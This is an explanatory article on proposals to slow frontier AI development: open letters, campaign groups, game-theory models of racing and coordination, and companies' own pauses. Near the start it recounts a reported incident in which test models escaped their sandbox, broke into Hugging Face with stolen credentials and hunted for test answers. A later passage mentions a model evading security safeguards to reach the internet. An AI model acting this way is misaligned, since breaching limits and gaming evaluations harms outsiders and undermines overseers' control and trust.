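# Slowing down AI development: the coordination problem, the policy levers and the work of persuasion

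## What slowing AI down means and who asks for it

Slowing down AI development means deliberately making the most capable AI models improve more slowly. The proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that train them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and several developers in China. Since 2023 researchers, campaigners and eventually the heads of some of these companies have asked for a slowdown, but in different forms. Some wanted a pause of a few months. Others want a ban on one kind of future system, the means to slow down later if needed, or slower progress starting now. Many people support one of these proposals and reject the rest, which they can do consistently.

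### How companies build frontier models

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge quantity of adjustable numbers. During training, the company's computers set these numbers automatically by feeding the network text, code and images, having it predict what comes next, and adjusting the numbers slightly after each error. Further training rewards the model for useful answers and for completing tasks, such as repairing a faulty program.

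An AI system's ability depends mostly on four ingredients. Compute is the computing power used in training, usually counted in arithmetic operations or in chips. Data is the material the system learns from. Algorithms are the training methods, and a better method gets more ability out of the same compute. Staff are the researchers and engineers who think up methods and run experiments. A slowdown has to act on at least one of these. Compute is the easiest target because advanced chips are physical goods that sit in large buildings and draw a lot of power, whereas a single employee can carry an algorithm out of a company in their memory.

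Training shapes a model by trial and reward, so its developers cannot simply inspect it to learn what it will do. Alignment is the work of making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes misalignment as the risk that a system's goals and behaviour diverge from those intentions, perhaps in ways that stay hidden until the system has more autonomy. In her example, from July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on hacking problems inside a sealed environment. The models escaped to the open internet through a previously unknown software flaw and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they looked for the answers to the test. They were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, but by means nobody at OpenAI wanted. Hugging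 Face noticed and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own testing.

Recursive self-improvement is the prospect of AI systems doing much of the work of building better AI systems, so that each advance speeds up the next. In terms of the four ingredients, software takes over from staff. This has partly happened already. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, notes that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding tool, and that OpenAI had one of its models cut the cost of running its services by 20%. The worry is that a misaligned model, one with the wrong goals, could shape its successors while the human staff understand less and less of the work. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan it would be "insane" to hand control of such a process to a system that is not clearly aligned.

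### The 2023 letter: a six-month pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that was the first request for a slowdown to reach a wide public. FLI is a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. The letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that same month, for "at least 6 months". It said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly.

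The request was narrower than much of the commentary suggested, and did not cover AI research in general or products already on sale. The companies were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, with outside experts to audit them, while lawmakers set up regulators and began tracking large concentrations of compute. One difficulty was that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published a few days later, suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for power, and applying the pause above some threshold. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and cited the 1970s, when biologists halted some recombinant DNA experiments until they had agreed on rules.

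More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Kahn (2023) reported on the letter for Fortune. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The text had leaked on social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters added the names of people who had never agreed to sign, so FLI had to tighten its checks. The total eventually reached 31,810.

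No frontier company paused, but according to FLI, UNESCO used the letter to press member states to adopt its ethical principles for AI. FLI also said that the labs would like to pause but feel competitive pressure to carry on, an explanation that has recurred throughout the debate since.

Two months later, many prominent researchers and executives signed a much milder text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no request for a slowdown, so signing it is poor evidence that someone favours a pause.

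### The 2025 statement: a prohibition with conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 call for a pause with a far more ambitious request. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most mental tasks. The prohibition would end only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build such AI safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. No such system exists, so the prohibition would stop work towards one and leave current products alone. Unlike the 2023 pause, it has no set end date.

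Signatories have described the statement differently. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Russell as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal global ban. Both readings fit the text. The severity of the prohibition would depend on how hard it is to meet the two conditions, scientific agreement and public consent, and the statement does not specify who would judge whether they have been met.

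The launch-day list had more than 700 names, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The signatories were unusually diverse politically. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two founders of modern AI, signed alongside the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry. Within days the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported almost 65,000 signatures. Later counts differ. The statement's own site shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while FLI's list of open letters shows 134,015. Most signatories are members of the public, so the total is a better measure of the campaign's reach than of expert opinion.

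Over the following months, campaigners continued to promote the idea and took it to legislators in several countries. People inside the companies made the next large appeal, and its organisers avoided the word "prohibition".

### The July 2026 statement: an option to slow down later

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign it. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and society may need more time. But every company and country is under pressure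 not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone at once. The signatories therefore want the US government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

The signatories are asking for the means to slow AI development, but not for anyone to use them yet. "Pacing" is also a weaker word than "pause" because it means continuing at a limited rate so that safety work and oversight can keep up. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

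*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By mid-September nearly 1,400 people had signed, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts that only 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind signed. Hardly anyone from xAI did. The list is remarkable for the seniority of some signatories, who include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

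The signatories hold different views on slowing AI down. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might soon become urgent. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the labs would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

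The sharpest criticism from the side of caution came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He thought phrases such as "strengthen oversight" made the danger sound like something ordinary methods could handle. thezvi thought the vague wording was necessary to get the signatures, since it let people sign who disagree about how bad the risk is and whether the time to act has come. That seems to explain why the list of signatories is so long, but it also means that nobody can cite the list as support for any particular slowdown.

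Within about a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American law, because they thought domestic rules might have to come before international ones. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the statement he had signed as Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models now, under a three-step plan that begins with outside evaluators inside each company.

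### Campaigners and opponents

Besides FLI, three organisations come up repeatedly on the side of slowing down, and all of them want more than Amodei does.

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has studied the control of superintelligent AI for over two decades, wants an international agreement to halt progress towards it.
- ControlAI briefs legislators and asks for a global prohibition on superintelligent AI. Leahy, who signed the 2023 letter, now directs its American work. In Canada, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* puts the demand as a "trust but verify" regime that the government should negotiate with other states.
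- PauseAI, a volunteer protest movement that began in 2023, asks for a worldwide pause on training the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers can show that they are safe.

The opponents have no comparable umbrella group, and their reasons differ. The Trump administration's main reason is China. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In September 2026, Trump said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering" and said that China had no plans to slow down (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*).

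*为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* (母, 2026) describes a different case made by two technology executives. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that innovation and safety go together and need no new law. In his view, a company should move as fast as it can and stop if it finds that it has lost control or that its product is unsafe. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that people will not use AI agents that fail to do what they ask, so any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind. Neither man objects to a company slowing down by itself, but both deny that it needs its rivals or the state to join it. Their argument works best for faults that customers can see, and less well for the Hugging Face incident, which involved an unreleased research model and harmed an outsider.

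The investor Michael Burry doubted the motives of the companies calling for restraint. He wrote that a slowdown protects firms that are already ahead, and that describing their products as dangerously powerful is good publicity before they go public. He also thinks that language models will never become general intelligence, which would make a slowdown unnecessary. His point about incumbents does not depend on that belief, and it applies to any scheme that the leading companies design for themselves.

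Another group defends open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, companies began signing a letter arguing that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Its 235 corporate backers include Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI signed later, so it supported both appeals. The two are compatible in principle, but a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so any slowdown that covers open weights would have to take effect before release.

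### Three tests of tractability

A measure is tractable if an identifiable body could adopt it, enforce it and detect evasion with means that it has or could soon get. Leicht and Singer similarly conclude that pacing would require an agreed industry standard for what counts as paced development, a way to evaluate compliance, and a government willing to remove legal obstacles and bind companies that defect.

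The pause proposed in 2023 needed the cooperation of only a handful of companies, since no others could train anything beyond GPT-4. But no American agency had the power to halt a training run, and although the signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable, they did not describe a method. A compute threshold would have helped, provided that someone could inspect the data centres.

The 2025 prohibition is harder on all three counts. Only states could adopt and enforce it, and most of the states that matter would have to take part. Evasion is especially hard to prevent because superintelligence is defined by what a finished system can do. An inspector who waited for that evidence would be too late, so a workable rule would have to stop development earlier, based on a measurable proxy such as training compute or performance on a test.

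*Pacing the Frontier* makes the proposal that is easiest to adopt, because the US government could begin with a research budget and some diplomacy, and there would be no rules yet for anyone to evade. The people who build the verification tools would then have to answer the hard questions. Singer describes the science of verification as nascent and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

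## Why developers race even when they would prefer to go slower

Verification matters because a developer that slows down needs to know whether its rivals are doing the same. The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said no company could step back alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had defected. If that comparison is right, a promise to go slower is unreliable, because everyone who makes it would gain by breaking it. But much of the same evidence fits an assurance game, in which each side is happy to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Which game the developers are playing depends heavily on how dangerous they think racing is.

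### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers are trying to build the same powerful system, and each can either go slow or race. The numbers here are made up for illustration. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If there is a catastrophe, each side instead gets −1, whoever caused it. If both developers go slow, each wins half the time and there is no risk of catastrophe. A developer that races alone wins 90% of the time and creates a risk r of catastrophe. If both race, each wins half the time, but the risk rises to 1.2r.

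The lone racer gets its prize only if no catastrophe occurs, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × (1 − r) − r, where r is the risk of catastrophe. When r is 10%, the payoff is 0.81 − 0.1, or 0.71. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| | r = 10% | r = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slow | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| One races: payoff to the racer | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| One races: payoff to the slow developer | −0.01 | −0.23 |
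| Both race | 0.32 each | −0.04 each |

At 10%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A developer that races gets 0.71 instead of 0.5 if its rival goes slowly, and 0.32 instead of −0.01 if its rival races too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both developers race and get 0.32 each, although both would prefer the 0.5 they would get if both went slowly.

At 30%, a developer with a slow rival is no longer tempted to race, because it gets 0.5 by going slow and only 0.33 by racing. But if the rival races, racing is still better, since the developer loses 0.04 by racing and 0.23 by going slow. Each developer wants to do what the other does, so this is an assurance game, and both going slow and both racing are stable outcomes. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly distinguishes coordination problems, where individual and collective interests mostly align, from competitive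 races, where they diverge, and notes that collective action is easier when they align.

The higher the risk, the less a developer in the assurance game needs to trust its rival before going slow. At a risk of 25%, it should go slow if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do so. That threshold falls to about 53% at a risk of 30%, and to 25% at a risk of 40%. Below a risk of about 21%, racing is better even if the rival is certain to go slow, and above about 57%, going slow is better even if the rival races.

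Evidence about danger and evidence about rivals therefore have different effects. Proof that a rival has slowed down can resolve an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma a developer learns from it only that it can get 0.71 by cheating. The parties to a prisoner's dilemma need penalties as well as inspections, or a reason to think the risk is higher. Disagreement about the risk can also lead both developers to race. If one puts the risk at 10% and the other at 30%, the first races whatever the other does, and the second races because it knows this.

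The assumption that a second racer multiplies the risk by 1.2 affects whether a developer should join a rival that is already racing. If a second racer added no risk, joining would be the better choice at any level of risk short of certain disaster, since the danger would be there anyway. People who say that someone else will build it regardless are assuming something close to this. If a second racer doubled the risk, a developer that put the risk from one racer at 30% should go slow even when its rival races, because joining would give it an expected payoff of −0.4 instead of −0.23. With doubling, the developers would never face an assurance game, only a prisoner's dilemma or no dilemma.

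Which game developers face also depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with losing. The example makes a catastrophe as bad as winning is good, which is odd if the catastrophe is human extinction. For a developer that counts it as ten times worse, the assurance game begins at a risk of about 4% and ends at 16%. Some people in the industry give estimates in this range. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told his followers he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. His estimate is for AI as a whole, not for one company's decision to race, so it can't be used directly as r. Still, someone who holds that view and cares about the outcome for everyone has little reason to see a prisoner's dilemma here.

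### How teams trade safety for speed

Real developers can choose how careful to be, and there are more than two of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models n teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

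A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. Giving up all precautions adds one point to a team's score, so if μ is 2, differences in skill can be worth up to two points.

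Each team lowers its safety level, s, until the expected loss from a further cut equals the expected gain. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a tiny cut of ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team wins, which each of the n teams does with probability 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety (s = 1) where the formula would give more than 1.

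Under the formula, with μ = 2 and maximum enmity, two teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. The risk rises to 33% with three teams and 60% with five. A team in a crowded race seldom wins, so its own carelessness seldom harms it, while the advantage from skipping precautions stays the same. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers the risk from 60% to 20%.

Less intuitively, the risk can rise as teams learn more about capabilities. With two hostile teams and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if all capabilities are public. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, so a leader with a close rival takes hardly any precautions.

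Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both patterns. If enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know one another's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

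Today's frontier companies look most like the public case with a small lead, which is a risky position in this model. They publish their benchmark scores and are rarely more than a few months apart. The model fits them poorly in other respects. It assumes a single race for one prize, whereas the companies sell a series of AI systems, see what goes wrong with each, and can talk to one another. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could use agreements to move away from the dangerous equilibrium. Their work is best read as showing whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, and the percentages should not be taken as forecasts.

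### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, looked for the conditions under which companies would hold back. All three worked with OpenAI at the time. They treat a company as cooperating if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and assume that it will do so when the expected payoff is higher than from defecting. Five things make this more likely:

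- High trust means that each company is more confident that the others will cooperate.
- Shared upside means that the companies gain more when they all cooperate.
- Low exposure means that a company loses less if it cooperates and the others do not.
- Low advantage means that a company gains less by exploiting the others' restraint.
- Shared downside means that the companies expect to suffer more if nobody cooperates.

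In the worked example, changing just one of these is enough to change the game. At a risk of 10%, the developers were in a prisoner's dilemma because a lone racer won 90% of the time. If a lone racer won only 65% of the time, a developer with a slow rival would get 0.485 by racing and 0.5 by going slow. The game would then be an assurance game, even though neither developer had become more afraid.

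The advantage of being first may sometimes be that small. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers to a market can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that they often do better than the first entrant. They acknowledge that their analysis covers the pessimistic case, in which going first is an advantage. Laws can also shrink the advantage. Drug companies compete on speed too, but regulators, courts and customers make them bear much of the cost of an unsafe product, which limits how much safety they can sacrifice for speed.

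Cooperation is also easier when the game has many rounds, because a company can build trust with small steps and retaliate if a rival cheats. Askell and colleagues think that rapid development could make the situation more like a single round, since a company that falls behind may never get another turn. This is one reason recursive self-improvement alarms people who hope for cooperation, because companies would have the least opportunity to build trust when they most needed it.

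The two papers seem to contradict each other on information because they mean different kinds of it. Askell and colleagues want companies to be more transparent, while Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more makes a race more dangerous. A company has more reason to hurry if it knows a rival is close behind, and less if it knows the rival is keeping to its safety rules. An inspection scheme would ideally reveal the rival's conduct and as little as possible about its progress, though that is difficult when the promise concerns the pace of progress itself.

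Companies could hold to a common safety standard and still compete for customers. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman defend competition because it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

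### What companies have done alone

Some frontier companies have promised to slow down alone, and a few have done so. If they were in a strict prisoner's dilemma with no other pressures on them, none would slow down alone.

The early promises came with conditions. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would decide which projects qualified. Anthropic went further in September 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, reasoning that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The slow developer in the example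 faces the same risk, and gets −0.23 if its rival races. On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a mechanism for a globally coordinated pause.

OpenAI held back in the summer of 2026 because of trouble with its own models. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company cut off internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, and later restored limited access. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced on 7 August that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety rules class as "critical". It said it would suspend any work on Astra that lacked stricter security. 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026) explains that a model at this level could find and exploit unknown flaws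 in many well-defended systems without human help.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned runs remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. The company used the time to better isolate its test environments and extend its monitoring, which was meant to flag suspicious activity within 30 minutes. It estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

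OpenAI paused its frontier training for two weeks while under commercial pressure, according to 刘 (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. Its revenue had grown by 18% in a quarter, its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and investors were unhappy that it trailed Anthropic. A company that cared only about its position would hardly have stopped its biggest runs then. However, the immediate sacrifice may have been small, because Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the halt would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September. Sceptics quoted by 刘 wondered whether safety might become a convenient excuse for training runs that had gone badly, and nobody outside the company could tell a genuine safety pause from such an excuse.

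Some people at OpenAI wanted more restraint. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

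Anthropic acted on 30 November without such a trigger. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that period, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, although staff may use it for safety and security work. The company paused the general release of new frontier models as well (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

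Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards. By Amodei's account, only a few months usually separate the American labs from one another, and their lead over China seldom exceeds a year, so six weeks is a substantial part of a lead. But he called the measures experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them if a rival pulls ahead. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors did not immediately object, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

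Anthropic imposed a 14-day waiting period on itself, while Amodei proposes that the law should require 60 to 90 days of every frontier company. He may have had several reasons for starting with a shorter period, but the difference is what one would expect from a company that would like to go slower and limits how far it will go alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that companies can sometimes pull each other towards caution, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, restraint can attract staff, which offsets some of the competitive disadvantage and makes it less risky for a company to go first. This seems plausible for measures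 that a rival can copy easily, such as a testing method. A company seems less likely to give up six weeks of its lead to win over job applicants. Amodei also admits that the approach works best for the company in front, and that staying in front speeds up the whole field.

### The dispute over whether AI is an arms race

Some critics think developers and governments have talked themselves into a race that does not serve them. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, compares three games. In her arms race, building weapons costs one unit and the better-armed player takes ten units from the other, so both always build. In a "suicide race", building by either player destroys everything, so no sensible player builds, whatever the other does. In an intermediate game, building brings a 50% chance of destruction. A player who builds alone can expect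 to lose one unit, and a player who holds back while the other builds can expect to lose ten. Each player therefore wants to do what the other does, which makes this an assurance game. Grace concludes that it is far from obvious that AI is an arms race.

Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which, unlike in the simple games, safety research can spread, so a cautious developer may make its rival's system safer. In one of her scenarios, a misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and a fully cautious player has no chance of winning. Full caution is still the best strategy, because half the benefit of the safety work reaches the rival, and a safer rival is worth more than an even chance of winning unsafely. The argument for holding back is much weaker if the rival ignores the research or if the research does not work on its system.

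In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), Grace observed that four of the people supposedly trapped in the race were Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all of whom say that AI is very dangerous. She asked whether a pause would really fail to happen if they decided on one together. She doubted that such powerful people would be unable to work out how to police it, and asked what exactly prevented them from talking to China's leader.

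Events soon partly tested Grace's challenge. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed within hours, according to Parekh. The same week, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had told staff at a meeting about the idea of a voluntary pause with rival labs, though consensus might be difficult. In November, individual companies took separate measures. The leaders had found it easy to agree in public, as Grace had predicted, but hard to turn this into a joint commitment, partly because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to. Her argument also works much better for an assurance game than for a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, leaders who trust each other can solve the problem with a phone call, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would still have a reason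 to break the agreement.

Supporters of racing reply that the four leaders are not the only competitors. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this view before arguing against it. The paper defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans in every mental domain. Supporters believe that AGI is feasible soon, and that whoever controls it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to take control over everyone else. They also think national security depends on who gets there first, and that other countries are racing or soon will be. If AI can speed up AI research, even a small lead might grow into a decisive one. On these assumptions, a country that holds back alone gets the worst possible result.

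The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expressed this view in September when he said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, that is nearly maximum enmity. Amodei wants to slow down but shares part of the concern. He rejects a full stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible.

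Even without China, each new developer makes a slowdown harder to coordinate. If one racer is enough to spoil a slowdown, and each of ten developers has an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do so is only 35%. Developers of open-weight models are also closing the gap with the leading companies, so a pause by the leaders would lose much of its effect once others caught up. Mark Zuckerberg thinks the market already rewards alignment, which suggests that Meta sees less to gain from joint restraint than Anthropic does.

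Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that racing is against a country's own interest even if it wins. A country that won by hurrying could still lose control of its AI, and a rival that feared domination might start a war to prevent it. The dangers they list rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one has little reason to dismiss the rest. They also doubt that reaching AGI first would bring complete domination. In the two-developer game, the dangers raise r and the doubts reduce the prize, and both make racing less attractive.

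They concede that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. If so, talk of a race could help create one. In the assurance game with a risk of 30%, a government that is 60% confident that its rival will hold back should hold back too, and one that is only 45% confident should race. A speech about winning no matter what could lower a rival's confidence from 60% to 45%, and the rival's reaction would then seem to prove the speech right. Askell and colleagues similarly warned that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. But gentler language will not stop the players from racing if they really are in a prisoner's dilemma, or if one of them wants supremacy for its own sake.

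Grace argues that if only fear of China stops the United States from accepting limits, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. She also notes that countries with very different cultures have, without any explicit agreement, held back from cloning and genetically modifying people, even though these technologies might have made them more competitive. AI is a much harder case, because cloning was never a source of large revenues or military power. Beijing has dismissed Amodei's appeal, but one would expect a government in either game to refuse to slow down first.

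## What extra time could buy and what delay could cost

Even if every developer agreed to slow down, the agreement would be worthwhile only if somebody used the extra time well. Meanwhile, people would keep dying of diseases that more capable AI might help to cure. Whether waiting is justified despite those deaths depends largely on how fast the danger from AI shrinks during the delay, which nobody has measured.

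### The argument for working on time first

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith explains why slowing down might matter at least as much as working on alignment, defences against misuse, or rules for products already on sale. He is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself. He argues that safety research fails, however good it is, if developers don't have time to make each generation of systems safe before they build the next. AI can do much of the research, which helps because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, but time still matters. Someone who accepts that humanity needs a slowdown to survive in some realistic scenarios, but rules one out anyway, is in effect planning to die in those scenarios.

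Extra time also helps with almost everything else. Legislators can pass laws, evaluators can develop better tests, and researchers may discover a danger nobody had thought of. An advocate could therefore rank a slowdown above any single safety technique and still think the technique is useful.

Grace thought in 2022 that people worried about AI had hardly considered slowing it down. Apart from her doubts about the arms-race comparison, her essay is mostly about their reasons for dismissing the idea. She objected to a double standard: they had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, then rejected a slowdown as unrealistic because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. Her own position was mild. She thought the first guess about trying to slow some AI research should be a strong "probably", and that the options deserved real thought before anyone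 dismissed them. Her definition of slowing down included a general fall in funding, moving researchers to less risky projects, and halting one kind of work until it is safe.

Grace argues that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time, contrary to the objection that nobody can stop them. Her examples include nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and a great deal of medicine. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can also be slow when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases show that economic pressure is weaker than people often assume. But the vaccine ban is an awkward example for advocates of caution, because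 it also shows that many people can die while regulators are being careful.

Others told Grace that a slowdown would need something like a world government. She answered that people often coordinate without any agreement. For example, hardly anyone eats sand, because hardly anyone wants to. If building a certain kind of AI would be bad even for the builder, spreading accurate information might achieve most of the coordination needed. This reply depends on the builders believing the information, and many of them don't.

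Some people also worried that campaigning for slower progress might betray AI researchers who were friendly to the safety community. Grace pointed out that the median researcher in surveys at the time gave a 5–10% chance of AI causing human extinction, so many of them had reason to welcome caution. Others objected that a delay would only postpone the end by a few years. She replied that people tend to treat any pressure towards AI as infinitely strong, and therefore see any delay short of forever as worthless. A law that catches most dangerous projects can still delay AI by a useful number of years.

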